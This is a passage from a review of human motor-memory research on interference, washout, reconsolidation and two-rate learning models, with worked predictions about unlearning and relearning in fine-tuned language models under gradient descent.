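Sing and Smith also note that retrograde interference, when researchers find it, usually affects performance by only 10 to 20%, whereas anterograde interference reached 50 to 60% in their own data. Anterograde interference that large could easily hide retrograde interference in an A-B-A experiment.

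Lerner, Albert and colleagues (2020) studied how long the slowdown lasts in *The Origins of Anterograde Interference in Visuomotor Adaptation*. Their 93 participants used a joystick. Four groups learned a 30° rotation and then the opposite one after a gap of 5 minutes, 1 hour, 6 hours or 24 hours. A control group of 20 learned only the second rotation.

In every experimental group, the first reaches under B were still biased towards the correction for A. This bias faded with time, but nearly half of it remained after 24 hours. People learned B more slowly than the control group after gaps of 5 minutes and 1 hour, however, and after 6 and 24 hours their learning rate was indistinguishable from the control group's.

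The researchers then fitted a simple model to each person's data. It had separate parameters for the starting bias, how much the person retained from one cycle to the next, and error sensitivity, which is the share of an error that a person corrects the next time. Only error sensitivity followed the same short-lived pattern as the slowdown. It stayed low at 5 minutes and 1 hour even when the researchers discarded the data from before the hand passed through zero, so the large errors at the start of B weren't the cause.

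Lerner and colleagues therefore distinguish a long-lasting memory of A, which gives people a bad start, from a short-lived loss of the ability to learn from errors. Earlier studies had often combined the two. Lerner's team disagrees with Sing and Smith about the loss of learning ability, because a model with fixed error sensitivity and a lingering slow process didn't reproduce the team's results. The two teams used different tasks, however. The later groups each had fewer than 20 people, so 6 hours is only a rough estimate of when learning recovers. Albert and colleagues also point out that Lerner's team did not suppress strategy by shortening preparation time, so people were probably using strategy as well as implicit adaptation.

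In Krakauer's first experiment, participants relearned A at least six days after B and did no better than beginners. A temporary drop in error sensitivity should have passed long before then, so slow learning is a poor explanation for the result. B may have blocked or damaged the memory of A, or lasting biases from the two rotations may have cancelled each other out.

How much B interferes with A may depend more on how people learn B than on what they learn. *Interference Between Motor Memories Arises From Implicit Recalibration* (2026) tested recall of A a day later, after people had learned B in different ways. Under standard conditions, they relearned A no better than beginners. When delayed feedback encouraged them to learn B by explicit strategy, most of the memory of A survived. When clamped feedback made them learn B implicitly, B again interfered strongly with A. Two solutions can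 apparently coexist if one is a plan people can adopt or drop, but they compete when both depend on recalibrating the same movements.

### Washout as a source of interference

In Krakauer's experiments, washout uncovered a memory that B had hidden, but washout can also hide a memory. Villalta, Landi and colleagues (2015), in *Extinction interferes with the retrieval of visuomotor memories*, varied the time between washing out a 40° rotation and reintroducing it. People showed more savings after 24 hours than after one minute, mainly in the middle and later parts of relearning. Washout seems to have suppressed the memory temporarily, because waiting a day could not have brought back a memory that had been erased.

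A short gap can therefore make a memory look weaker than it is. This also makes results from different laboratories harder to compare, since a laboratory that tests relearning right after washout may find less savings than one that sends people home first.

Avraham and Ivry ran five experiments with 236 people to find out why implicit adaptation weakens on relearning. People might become desensitised, responding less to an error after seeing it many times, or what they experience during washout might interfere with relearning. To prevent people from using strategies, the researchers used the fixed 15° false feedback and told them to ignore it, then hid the cursor and measured the aftereffect.

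| People | Experience before the round being tested | Aftereffect compared with first learning |
|---|---|---|
| 44 | Learning, then washout with a visible cursor | 3.48° smaller |
| 44 | Learning, then washout with no feedback | 0.18° smaller, not significant |
| 44 | Learning, then gradual washout without obvious opposite errors | 3.09° smaller |
| 44 | 85 cycles of ordinary reaching, with no earlier learning at those targets | 3.46° smaller |
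| 60 | 5, 45 or 85 cycles of ordinary reaching | About 0.04° smaller per extra cycle |

In the first experiment, washout began with the false feedback on the opposite side of the target, which drew people's hands back without their noticing. Participants then saw a normal cursor for the rest of the 110 cycles. Their relearning was weaker, as in the research group's earlier work, but either hypothesis could explain that.

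The second experiment distinguished between the hypotheses. People had just as much exposure to the original error and made just as many reaches during washout, but they made those reaches without seeing a cursor. If the desensitisation hypothesis were right, relearning should still have been weaker, but it wasn't.

In this experiment, reaching without feedback brought people only part of the way back to baseline, so they started the second round ahead, which could have concealed some weakening. Avraham and Ivry answer that the two learning curves had converged by the time they measured the aftereffect. How far each person had returned to baseline was also unrelated to how well they relearned (correlation 0.02), and even those who had returned all the way showed no weakening.

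In the third experiment, the researchers tested whether the interference came from the errors in the opposite direction that people see when a disturbance ends. They hid these errors by rotating the cursor to offset each person's adaptation. If someone's hand had drifted 19° clockwise, they rotated the cursor 19° anticlockwise, so it still landed near the target. They then reduced the rotation by 1° per cycle until the cursor was normal. The remaining errors averaged only 2.9° in the opposite direction, well within the ordinary scatter of people's reaches. Relearning was nearly as weak as in the first experiment, which the researchers hadn't expected.

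The fourth experiment tested the remaining possibility, that ordinary feedback interferes even when it contains no conspicuous error. People reached to two pairs of targets on opposite sides of the screen. At the first pair, they learned with false feedback, washed out that learning and then relearned. At the second pair, they made ordinary reaches for 85 cycles before getting false feedback for the first time. Their learning at the second pair was 3.46° weaker than their initial learning at the first. Relearning at the first pair was about as weak, at 2.21° below initial learning.

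Desensitisation can't explain this, because people had never experienced the error at those targets. Nor can retrograde interference, because they had no earlier adaptation there to damage. The fourth experiment therefore gives good evidence for anterograde interference, which is hard to isolate in A-B-A studies. It didn't rule out the possibility that something people learned during washout on one side of the screen had spread to the other.

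The fifth experiment closed most of that gap by removing the earlier learning altogether. People practised ordinary reaching at three pairs of targets, one for 5 cycles, one for 45 and one for 85, then received the false feedback at all three together. The more they had practised at a pair, the less they adapted there, with a difference of about 3° between the least and most practised pairs. General tiredness or boredom would have affected all three pairs, so the interference must have been tied to the particular movements people had practised.

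Avraham and Ivry compare this with latent inhibition in animals. An animal that has heard a tone many times with no consequence is slower to learn that the tone now predicts a shock. Similarly, many uneventful reaches to a target may teach people that nothing unusual happens there. The comparison doesn't quite fit the second experiment, since reaching without feedback ought to resemble hearing the tone alone. Avraham and Ivry suggest that when feedback disappears right after learning, people's movements stay adapted to the disturbance. If so, a long run of no-feedback reaches at the very start of a session should weaken later learning, which would be simple to test.

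Desensitisation may still play some part. In *Learning the same motor task twice impairs its retention*, people who learned the same task twice retained less from the second session if it began two minutes after the first, but not if it began an hour or a day later. A third session made retention worse still. Ordinary reaches beforehand did not impair retention. This need not contradict Avraham and Ivry, because they measured how much people adapted in the first place, not how well they kept the adaptation. Avraham and Ivry accept that both mechanisms could operate.

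Avraham and Ivry's results also weaken one proposed resolution of the dispute over implicit savings. Hadjiosif and colleagues had suggested that adaptation has a short-lived part that speeds up on relearning, but that long pauses between reaches to the same target hide it. In Avraham and Ivry's fourth experiment, the median pause between reaches to a target area was only 1.92 seconds, so by their estimate about 95% of any short-lived part should have survived. Relearning was still weaker. Avraham and Ivry think Hadjiosif's participants hadn't fully abandoned their strategies, which is plausible, but these experiments didn't test it.

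The link to particular movements may explain why some skills last for decades even though interference occurs so easily. Few everyday activities resemble riding a bicycle closely enough to interfere with it. Avraham and Ivry cite experienced cyclists who had trouble on a normal bicycle after learning to ride one whose front wheel turned the opposite way from the handlebars.

### Two predictions for fine-tuned models

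Both predictions are inferences from the motor results.

The first is that the method developers use to remove a capability should affect how quickly it returns, even among models that perform equally badly before relearning. Avraham and Ivry found a similar effect in people's implicit adaptation, and Kitago and colleagues found signs of it in people who were free to use strategy. The two studies differ on which method leads to faster relearning. After washout without feedback, implicit adaptation did not weaken in Avraham and Ivry's study, but Kitago and colleagues detected no savings.

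Implicit adaptation is probably the better guide to fine-tuning, because gradient descent adjusts weights in response to error without a deliberate plan. If so, a model that loses some facts while training on unrelated text should recover them faster than one that loses them while training on different answers to the same questions. Training on unrelated text is only roughly comparable to reaching without feedback, because it still changes the weights.

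The second prediction is that training on competing content should slow relearning most. Suppose developers want a model to forget which city is the capital of an invented country. They could make the correct answer less probable, train the model to say it doesn't know, or teach it a different city. Teaching a different city is the closest to learning an opposite rotation, so the model should relearn the original answer most slowly after that method. Safety training that teaches refusals may compete in the same way.

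The motor results suggest two limits on this slowdown. In Sing and Smith's experiment, the slowdown stopped growing after a few dozen trials, so further competing training might add little to it. Avraham and Ivry found the slowdown only for the movements people had practised, so a model that has learned a false capital from direct questions might relearn the true one at normal speed from stories or travel guides.

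Anyone testing the prediction would have to separate a bad start from slow learning, as Lerner did. A model that confidently gives the wrong city needs some training just to stop giving that answer. Counting from a matched start instead of the first training step would avoid exaggerating the slowdown.

Two differences between people and models could make the comparison fail. First, Lerner's participants regained their normal rate of learning within hours, and Villalta's recovered more savings after a day, whereas interference in a stored model will not change unless someone trains it further. Second, Lerner's explanation depends on a change in error sensitivity, but the person running a relearning test sets the model's learning rate and can start with a fresh optimiser, so any slowdown has to come from where earlier training left the weights. That is closer to Sing and Smith's account, in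 which some of the first adaptation remains after behaviour has returned to zero and slows the next.

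## Experiments on people: whether recalled motor memories can be rewritten

Researchers who study interference generally expect new learning to disrupt an old memory less than a recent one. Under the reconsolidation hypothesis, however, new learning could overwrite even a stable memory for a brief period after it is recalled. If motor memories worked this way, and language models did something similar, the best time to remove a piece of knowledge from a model would be just after the model had recalled it.

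### From rats to finger tapping

The idea comes from animal experiments. In the late 1960s, researchers found that an electroconvulsive shock could make rats lose an established memory, but only if a cue had just reminded them of it. The finding attracted little attention until 2000, when an experiment by Nader and colleagues revived interest in it, according to *Molecular Mechanisms of Reconsolidation-Dependent Memory Updating*. They taught rats to fear a tone by pairing it with a foot shock. A day later they played the tone alone, then immediately infused the amygdala, a brain region that fear memories depend on, with a drug that blocks protein synthesis. The next day the rats were less afraid of the tone. The drug had no such effect on rats that received it without hearing the tone again.

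Brain cells need new proteins to store a memory long-term, so the usual interpretation is that hearing the tone had started a second round of storage, which the drug interrupted.

Researchers can't inject these drugs into people's brains, so many human studies use new learning to disrupt the memory instead. Most of the motor studies use finger tapping. On the first day, people repeatedly type a short sequence, such as 4-1-3-2-4, with their weaker hand. On the second day, they briefly type it again, which counts as recall, and then learn a different sequence. On the third day, the researchers test them on the original sequence.

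Walker and colleagues introduced this version in 2003, and it became one of the most cited demonstrations of reconsolidation in people. Sixteen participants recalled the old sequence just before learning the new one. By the third day, their accuracy on the old sequence had fallen by about 57%, although their speed had barely changed. People who skipped either the recall or the new sequence improved.

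### Attempts to repeat the result

Hardwicke, Taqi and Shanks (2016), in *Postretrieval new learning does not reliably induce human memory updating via reconsolidation*, repeated Walker's procedure four times, with 16 people each time. They wrote their own software for the first attempt and used software from Walker's team for the second. In the last two, they made the task harder because their participants had made fewer errors than Walker's.

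None of the four attempts reproduced the loss. On average, accuracy on the old sequence fell by less than 1% between recall and the final test, and speed rose by about 4%. The combined accuracy results were about six times as likely if new learning after recall did no damage as they were under the reconsolidation hypothesis. Including Walker's result reduced that ratio to about two, so the accuracy evidence against the effect is not overwhelming. For speed, the ratio was over 30 with or without Walker's result.

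Hardwicke and colleagues also ran three experiments, again with 16 people each, in which participants memorised strings of ten digits or letters. They scored recall from 0 to 1 (perfect). People who recalled the old string before learning a new one scored 0.64 on the last day, and people who went straight to the new string scored 0.49. The difference was in the opposite direction to the prediction, but it wasn't statistically significant. The comparison is a little biased against the hypothesis because the recall session also gave people two more chances to study the old string.

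Walker and his colleague Robert Stickgold suggested several possible reasons for the failure, including a wider range of ages and session times. Hardwicke and Shanks answer in *Reply to Walker and Stickgold* that neither was appreciably related to the results. Walker and Stickgold also cited two brain-stimulation studies as independent replications. According to Hardwicke and Shanks, people in those studies still improved slightly between the second and third days, but less than a control group did. In Walker's original experiment, people lost more than half of their accuracy.

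### How long the window stays open

If recalling a motor memory makes it changeable for a limited time, the timing of that period might explain the conflicting results. In *Reconsolidation of Motor Memories Is a Time-Dependent Process*, De Beukelaar, Woolley and colleagues (2016) had 48 people learn a sequence and type it ten times the next day, which took about 14 seconds. Four groups of 12 then waited 0, 20, 40 or 60 seconds before starting the rival sequence.

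Only the 20-second group did significantly worse on the third day. The 0- and 40-second groups declined slightly and the 60-second group improved slightly, but none of these changes was significant. A test for a steady trend toward less damage after longer delays gave a one-sided *p* of 0.03.

That is modest support for a window that closes within a minute. If the memory becomes vulnerable on recall and then recovers, the group that didn't wait should have suffered most, but it didn't. The researchers tentatively suggest that the memory needs a few seconds to become fully unstable, but they proposed this after seeing the result. All four groups recalled the old sequence and learned a new one, so the experiment couldn't show that recall was necessary for the damage. The damage appeared only in the first 30-second trial of the final test, and people recovered over the next two.

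The same laboratory had earlier reported that recall lasting under a minute left a memory open to damage, while longer recall did not. Some researchers use this to explain why Hardwicke's participants, who typed the old sequence for three 30-second trials, lost nothing. But this explanation makes Walker's original result harder to explain, because Walker's participants also typed the old sequence for three 30-second trials, and their loss was far larger than any found since.

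### Damage without recall

Gabitov, Boutin and colleagues (2017), in *Re-stepping into the same river*, kept recall short and measured the rhythm of people's typing as well as its speed. With practice, each person develops a consistent pattern of longer and shorter gaps between key presses. If someone starts slowly on the final day and then recovers by retrieving the old memory, that pattern should return too, but it may not if they are learning the sequence from scratch.

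The researchers trained 70 people and split them into four groups for the second day. In *Susceptibility of consolidated procedural memory to interference* (2019), they added a fifth group that learned the rival sequence without recalling the old one.

| What people did on day two | People | Faster on day three than at the end of day one? | Did the day-one rhythm return during the final test? |
|---|---|---|---|
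| Recalled the old sequence, then learned the rival immediately | 20 | No | No |
| Recalled the old sequence, then learned the rival 8 hours later | 15 | Yes | No |
| Recalled the old sequence only | 20 | Yes | No |
| Neither | 15 | No | Yes |
| Learned the rival without recalling the old sequence | 15 | No | No |

People who recalled the old sequence on the second day were already faster than at the end of training. Those who learned the rival sequence straight afterwards lost this overnight gain, but they didn't fall below the speed they had reached on the first day. Their accuracy hardly changed.

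Gabitov and colleagues think this was a real change to the memory, because people regained speed without regaining the old rhythm. But they reject reconsolidation as the explanation. If the rival sequence had stopped the memory from stabilising again, they argue, people should have returned to the rhythm they had at the end of the first day, before the overnight improvement. Instead, their typing moved further away from that rhythm. They propose that people stored the rival sequence in a form that overlapped with the old one, and that the two memories then competed.

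The fifth group hadn't recalled the old sequence, yet they ended up no better at it than the people who had, which makes reconsolidation look even less likely. Gabitov and colleagues conclude that a rival sequence can damage an established motor memory whether or not the person has just recalled it.

This conclusion is weaker than it appears. People who did nothing on the second day also showed no gain on the third, so the rival sequence may not be why the fifth group didn't gain. The case for damage therefore depends on rhythm, which returned in the people who had done nothing but not in those who had learned the rival. But rhythm is an indirect sign of what someone remembers. The two groups that kept their speed had clearly not lost the sequence, yet they didn't return to the day-one rhythm either.

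Recall did clearly seem to matter for the *new* sequence. People who learned it without first recalling the old one were faster at it the next day, while those who had just recalled the old one were not. The researchers always tested the old sequence first, which could have affected scores on the new one, but the order was the same for every group. The result fits the idea that recalling one sequence while learning another links the two and harms both.

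### Rotations

Tapping a known sequence faster is quite different from adapting to a cursor rotation, so results from tapping experiments may not apply to adaptation, even if they are sound.

*Reactivation Protects Human Motor Memories Against Interference from Competing Inputs*, a 2025 preprint, reports a direct test on rotations. People learned rotation A on the first day, learned the opposite rotation B on the second, and returned to A on the third. Some also practised A briefly just before learning B. B interfered with A, but no more in people who had just recalled A than in those who hadn't.

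The researchers then added a washout period of ordinary reaching with no rotation, either right after B or on the third day, just before the final round of A. When the washout came right after B, people who had recalled A beforehand kept more of A than those who had not. Recall gave no such protection when the washout came on the third day. The researchers suspect that the early washout prevented B from consolidating.

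This result is the most relevant one in humans for the comparison with adaptation, and it contradicts the reconsolidation prediction. It also fits evidence that recall works as practice. In *Reactivation-induced motor skill learning* (2021), people improved at a motor sequence after recalling it for only 30 seconds at a time on separate days.

In some adaptation tasks, there may be little interference for recall to amplify. Maeda (2018) describes an earlier experiment on walking with prism lenses in which learning an opposing shift barely affected relearning. Force-field tests of reconsolidation, in which a robot pushes on the arm, seem to be rarer than rotation tests, so it is hard to say whether the result holds for force fields.

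### Erased, or hard to reach

Even a clear loss of performance after recall wouldn't prove that a memory had been overwritten, because the competing memory might only be blocking access to it. Hardwicke and colleagues complain that reconsolidation studies often ignore this possibility, even though performance has recovered after apparent erasure in several animal experiments.

The quick recovery in de Beukelaar's 20-second group looks more like a temporary block than an erased memory, and the team accept that they hadn't deleted anything. But neither quick recovery nor savings is enough to establish whether a memory was blocked or erased.

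Fear research has the same problem. According to *Memory engram stability and flexibility*, scientists still disagree over whether repeatedly presenting a feared cue without the shock undoes the original memory or creates a second memory that inhibits it. Some researchers have reported that people lost a fear for more than a year after recall combined with this training, but other teams have failed to reproduce the basic effect.

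None of this shows that reconsolidation doesn't exist. New learning is a crude substitute for a drug, and there is some evidence from drug studies of motor memory. *Gradual consolidation of skilled sequential movements in primary motor cortex* found that blocking protein synthesis in monkeys affected well-practised movement sequences less than newer ones. The paper suggests that the memory may become unstable every time the animal practises. Positive results with people also continue to appear. In *Reactivation fails to offer the improvement sleep does*, people who recalled what they had learned and then met interference did worse than every other group, although their decline was only just significant (*p* = 0.049).

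The human evidence doesn't support the practical claim that recalling a motor skill and then learning a competing one reliably rewrites the original. The largest reported effect failed to replicate, later effects were small or brief, and in the rotation experiments the original memory was protected instead.

### What could count as recall in a model

Since running a model doesn't change its weights, the nearest equivalent to the human procedure is to train the model briefly on the target material and then immediately train it to lose that material. The brief training changes the weights, so it is closer to giving someone extra practice than to reminding them of something.

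Whether the extra practice helps or hinders removal may depend on the removal method. Suppose a model gives the correct one-word answer a probability *p*. Just before converting its scores for the possible words into probabilities, the model has a raw score for that answer. The standard training loss implies that one step pushes this score down in proportion to

- 1 − *p*, if gradient ascent makes the correct answer less probable
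- *p*, if ordinary training teaches a different answer

If rehearsal raises *p* from 0.6 to 0.99, the initial push from gradient ascent shrinks from 0.4 to 0.01, so unlearning by that method would start very slowly. The initial push from replacement training grows from 0.6 to 0.99, because there is a larger error to correct. This is the closest thing here to a memory becoming easier to change when recalled, but it applies only to the first step. The rehearsed answer also starts with a higher score, so training has to lower it further, and a large initial change may not last.

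Rehearsal can also affect the first steps of removal if the optimiser keeps its running averages between the two phases. Those steps will still contain some push towards the target, which would hinder removal. This effect fades with further steps, not with time, and starting the removal phase with a fresh optimiser eliminates it.

Unlearning methods that explicitly draw on reconsolidation seem to be rare, if any exist. *A Neuro-inspired Interpretation of Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) cites research on amnesia and memory consolidation, but it is about why some training examples are harder to unlearn than others. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists a method called "Reveal and release" that repeatedly unlearns using text the model generated itself. This resembles recalling a memory and then altering it, but generating the text doesn't change the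 weights, so any benefit would have to come from choosing better material to unlearn, not from making the memory unstable. Neither paper is evidence that rehearsal makes unlearning last.

Taken at face value, reconsolidation predicts that rehearsing a fact just before removing it should make the removal more durable. The rehearsed model would then relearn the fact more slowly than one that had only undergone removal, even if both started from the same point. This prediction is an inference from the human and animal work, and it seems unlikely to hold, because the effect is doubtful in people and a stored model has no memory-stabilising process to interrupt. A test would be easy to run, but rehearsal is more likely to make the fact harder to remove or to make no lasting difference.

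## Mathematical theory: models of adaptation and of gradient descent

Smith and colleagues showed that a single pair of simple equations can produce savings, interference and spontaneous recovery. The equations fail to account for savings when a long washout comes before relearning. The reason is relevant to language models, because a similar argument limits how gradient descent can produce savings.

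### Two processes that forget at different rates

Smith and colleagues treat a person's correction as the sum of a slow process and a fast one. Let *f* be the disturbance, with 1 for a full-strength force field, −1 for its opposite and 0 for no field, and let *x* be the person's total correction on the same scale. The error on each trial is

*e* = *f* − *x*, where *x* = slow state + fast state

Both processes then change by the same rule:

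new state = retention × old state + learning rate × *e*

Retention is the fraction of its state that a process keeps from one trial to the next, and the learning rate is the fraction of the error that it adds to that state. Smith and colleagues estimated both from force-field data.

| Process | Retention (95% interval) | Learning rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.992 (0.990 to 0.994) | 0.02 (0.013 to 0.025) |
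| Fast | 0.59 (0.43 to 0.76) | 0.21 (0.10 to 0.35) |

The fast process learns about ten times as much from each error as the slow process does, but it loses 41% of its state by the next trial, while the slow process loses less than 1%.

Suppose someone practises until each process forgets as much on every trial as it learns. The experimenter then reverses the field for a few trials and finally brings back the original one. Putting the fitted values into the equations gives these states:

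| Stage | Slow | Fast | Total correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of long training | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| After 1 reversed trial | 0.58 | −0.29 | 0.29 |
| After 4 reversed trials | 0.50 | −0.51 | −0.01 |
| After 1 trial of relearning | 0.52 | −0.09 | 0.43 |
| A novice after 1 trial | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.23 |

After four reversed trials, this person's reaches look like a novice's. One trial of relearning then brings the correction to 0.43, which takes a novice ten trials.

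The error on that trial adds about 0.23 to the correction, as it does for a novice. The extra 0.20 comes from forgetting, because the fast process loses 41% of its adaptation to the reversed field while the slow process keeps nearly all of its adaptation to the original. If both processes had the same retention, the two equations would reduce to one and there would be no savings, even if their learning rates differed.

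The same state also produces interference. If the reversed field stays on for ten more trials, the slow process keeps contributing a correction in the old direction, so the person reaches a correction of only 0.16 in the new direction, whereas a novice would reach 0.43 in ten trials.

To produce spontaneous recovery, the experimenter clamps the error at zero after the four reversed trials. With no error to drive learning, both processes decay. The fast process decays first and stops cancelling the slow one, so the total correction rises from about zero to 0.20 after one trial and 0.46 after eight, then falls to about 0.22 after a hundred as the slow process decays too.

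### The evidence for two rates

Smith and colleagues designed their experiment to rule out a rival model, which Kojima and colleagues had proposed in their work on savings in monkeys' eye movements. In that model, one process only makes movements larger and another only makes them smaller. It also produces savings, but it predicts no rebound when the error is clamped at zero.

The 14 participants reached back and forth between two targets. On inward reaches, they had about 130 trials in one force field, including occasional clamped trials, and then 15 in the opposite field. Half met the two fields in the reverse order. The researchers then clamped the error for the last 95 inward reaches.

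People's sideways force began at zero or slightly below, and its rebound towards the first field had largely faded by trial 90. The rebound was clear in the whole group (*p* < 0.0001) and in each half of it. With 15 reversed trials instead of the four in the worked example, the equations predict a force of about −0.17 at the start of the clamped phase and a rebound that peaks at about 0.24, which matches the general pattern in people.

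Smith and colleagues estimated the retention and learning rates from this experiment, so the close fit is weaker evidence for the model than it looks. In a better test, Sing and Smith applied the 2006 values, unchanged, to their own interference data. The equations accounted for 91% of the variation between their groups.

We can't tell from reaching behaviour how the fast and slow processes are connected. Smith and colleagues show that two processes working in parallel can produce exactly the same reaches as a chain in which only the fast process learns from the error and the slow process learns from the fast one.

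The fast process may also be partly a strategy. In *A software tool for at-home measurement of sensorimotor adaptation*, 16 people learned a rotation at home and then its opposite, until their hands were back near baseline. When the researchers then hid the cursor and told them to move straight to the target, their hands went back towards the first correction. If so, the rebound happened because people dropped a strategy when told to, and a retention of 0.59 per trial may not describe the decay of any memory.

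Two rates may also be too few to model motor adaptation. In *Timescales of motor memory formation in dual-adaptation*, Forano and Franklin (2020) had 20 people learn two opposite force fields at once, each with its own visual cue. Both adaptations rebounded when the researchers clamped the error. The best models included a third, "ultraslow" process. The recovered memory hardly faded over several hundred clamped trials, whereas Smith's slow process would have lost more than half its strength in the first hundred.

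### Why a long washout is a problem

In their abstract, Forano and Franklin list savings among the two-rate model's successes, but in their introduction they say the model can't reproduce savings. Either statement can be right, depending on what happens between the two rounds of learning.

The worked example used a reversed field, which leaves the two processes large and opposite in sign. Ordinary washout, with *f* = 0, shrinks both. With Smith's values, about 1.4% of the slow state remains after 200 washout trials. The first relearning trial then gives a correction of 0.236, compared with 0.230 for a novice, which is too small a difference for any experiment to detect.

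Changing the numbers doesn't help much, because the model is linear and its parameters stay fixed. In any such model, the effects of successive disturbances simply add up:

relearning curve = novice's curve + what the person would have done if washout had continued

If the person would have gone on reaching normally, the last term is zero, and relearning looks exactly like first learning.

Zarahn and colleagues made this argument and tested it on 14 people. Six learned a 30° rotation, had eight trials of the opposite rotation, and then relearned the original. The other eight learned a 45° rotation, had 40 washout trials, and then relearned it. Savings were almost the same size in both groups. The fixed two-rate model explained an average of 65% of the savings after the opposite rotation, but only 1.5% after washout.

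Forty trials were probably enough, since less than 1% of the slow state would remain after them at the average rates fitted to Zarahn's washout group. With Smith's values, 43% would remain, but Zarahn's participants learned rotations much faster than Smith's learned force fields.

The hidden correction that Hadjiosif found after 40 washout trials is a bigger worry. The savings that Hadjiosif found after 800 washout trials are therefore probably the strongest evidence against the fixed model.

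Zarahn and colleagues fit the data much better by letting the retention and learning rates change between phases of the session. In their one-process version, the average learning rate rose from 0.15 in the first round to 0.38 in the second, and the model explained about 88% of the savings after washout. After a penalty for the extra parameters, its overall fit was better than the fixed model's, but not significantly.

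A higher fitted learning rate describes savings but does not explain it. Zarahn and colleagues assumed that people learn rotations without using a strategy, but later experiments showed that they often use one. Recalling a strategy would also raise the fitted rate. *Estimating the Relevance of World Disturbances* describes the linear model's limitation more generally, as the lack of a way to keep washout from undoing what someone has learned.

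### A memory for errors

One way to repair the theory is to explain why the learning rate changes. Herzfeld, Vaswani and colleagues (2014), in *A Memory of Errors in Sensorimotor Learning*, propose that people remember the errors they have made as well as the corrections they have learned:

new estimate = *a* × old estimate + η(*e*) × *e*

Here *a* is retention, and η(*e*) is error sensitivity, which can vary with the error's size and direction. If the next error is on the same side, the person probably corrected too little, so sensitivity to errors like the first one goes up. If the next error is on the opposite side, that sensitivity goes down. Washout brings the estimate back to zero but can leave the new sensitivities in place, so savings can survive it.

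To test this, the researchers trained three groups of nine people with forces that either tended to persist from trial to trial or switched direction at various rates. People learned more from the same error when forces persisted and less when the forces switched quickly.

A second experiment tested whether sensitivity depends on the particular error. Sixteen people had to produce a steady force while the experimenters disturbed it. Rapidly switching disturbances of 8 newtons made people less sensitive to errors of that size. A slowly switching disturbance of +4 newtons then made them more sensitive to an error of −4, although they had experienced that error only when the disturbance ended and had never practised the correction for a −4 disturbance. Both changes in sensitivity were present at the end.

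In the last experiment, groups of ten people adapted to rotations. Those who experienced a sudden rotation, then a long washout, then the same rotation again relearned it faster than novices. Those who were first introduced to the rotation gradually, and so avoided large errors, relearned it no faster than novices. People whose only earlier experience was the *opposite* rotation also learned faster than novices when that rotation had ended abruptly. Removing it gradually, or adding a short pause that reduced the errors at the start of washout, eliminated the benefit.

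This fits Leow's results and has the same weakness, because the rotation experiment didn't separate strategy from implicit adaptation.

Avraham's experiments with fixed false feedback are harder to reconcile with the theory. Seeing the same error trial after trial should have made people more sensitive to it, yet they adapted less the second time. Herzfeld and colleagues suspect that the memory of errors affects only a fast process. That might explain the mismatch if false feedback mainly trains a slow process, but nobody has shown that it does.

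### Working out which situation this is

Heald, Lengyel and Wolpert (2021), in *Contextual inference underlies the learning of sensorimotor repertoires*, model a person as keeping a separate memory for each situation they have met, rather than assuming there is a single correction to learn. In this model, called COIN (for "contextual inference"), the person continually estimates the probability of being in each situation. Their movement is an average of the memories, weighted by those probabilities.

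A person can therefore improve either by changing a memory or by changing how much they use it. Heald and colleagues call the first proper learning and the second apparent learning. Suppose someone remembers a correction of 0.75 for a force field but thinks there is only a 10% chance that the field is on. If we ignore their other memories, they will correct by 0.075. One bad reach might raise the probability to 80% and the correction to 0.60 without changing the memory.

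Savings then arise because people expect a disturbance more after they have met it once. Interference arises because long experience of one disturbance makes a switch to another seem unlikely. Heald and colleagues used the settings that fitted 40 people in their own experiments to simulate Coltman's savings data and Sing and Smith's interference data, without changing those settings. The simulations reproduced both patterns, and neither was due to the rate at which memories changed.

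Their most direct test against the two-rate model used 16 people, who learned a force field for 125 trials and its opposite for 15, then made 150 reaches in a clamp. For half of them, the researchers replaced the third and fourth clamped reaches with reaches in the original field. The two-rate model predicts a quick jump towards the old correction that fades quickly. People did return strongly to the old correction, but much of the recovery lasted until the end of the session. After a penalty for its two extra parameters, the COIN model fitted six of the eight people in each group better than the two-rate model did.

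That is good evidence that people can bring back a whole correction after a couple of reminders. It's weaker evidence for COIN, because its probabilities can't be observed directly and the model is flexible enough to fit many results. *Modeling human visuomotor adaptation with a disturbance observer framework* describes a competing model that doesn't use these probabilities. Like COIN, it allows "silent" changes, which alter a person's internal state before they show up in movement.

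There is still no standard model of savings. *Contextual effects in sensorimotor adaptation adhere to associative learning rules* lists studies that explain savings by several learning processes, changing learning rates, or both. *Structuring the World*, a review, favours context as the explanation for savings, interference and recovery in motor learning and other kinds of learning.

### Why plain gradient descent gives no savings

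None of these papers applies its argument to fine-tuning, but Zarahn's has a close parallel there. The algebra below is standard for linear models, but using it to interpret relearning tests is an inference.

Suppose a network's output on each training item is a weighted sum of fixed features. Put the features in a table Φ, with one row per item, and the weights in a list *w*, so that the outputs are Φ*w*. If *y* is the list of correct outputs, the remaining errors, or residuals, are *r* = *y* − Φ*w*. Training minimises half the sum of the squared residuals, and one step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives

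*w*(t+1) = *w*(t) + η Φᵀ *r*(t)

where Φᵀ is the table with its rows and columns swapped. Multiplying by Φ and subtracting from *y* gives the new residuals:

*r*(t+1) = *y* − Φ*w*(t) − η ΦΦᵀ *r*(t) = (*I* − η*K*) *r*(t), where *K* = ΦΦᵀ

*I* is the identity matrix, which leaves a list of numbers unchanged when multiplied by it. Each entry of *K* measures how much two items' features overlap, and therefore how much training on one item changes the output for the other. For a single item with *K* = 1 and η = 0.1, the residual shrinks by 10% at every step.

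The last equation doesn't depend on the weights or the training history. If two models give the same outputs on the training items, they have the same residuals, and those residuals will shrink identically at every later step, even if one model learned the items and lost them while the other never saw them. Their weights can be very different, but only in ways that don't affect their outputs on the training items, and training on those items doesn't change that difference.

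The two-rate model produces savings from a matched start because its processes forget at different rates. Plain gradient descent has no forgetting term, so every weight has a retention of 1. Developers often add weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step. If it shrinks them all by the same proportion, matched models still relearn identically.

Gradient descent doesn't produce spontaneous recovery, for a similar reason. When the residuals are zero, the gradient is zero and the weights stay where they are. A stored model isn't training, so nothing in it can fade and uncover an older behaviour. Any rebound must come from further training or a change in how people run the model.

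An exception is possible when developers fine-tune a model by training a small set of added weights, called an adapter, and leaving the original weights unchanged. If they train the adapter to unlearn a behaviour and then keep training it on other material with weight decay, the adapter will slowly shrink and the old behaviour could return, much as Smith's fast process fades to reveal the slow one. However, with a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay setting of 0.01, each step would shrink the adapter by about one part in a million.

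### What could make a network relearn faster

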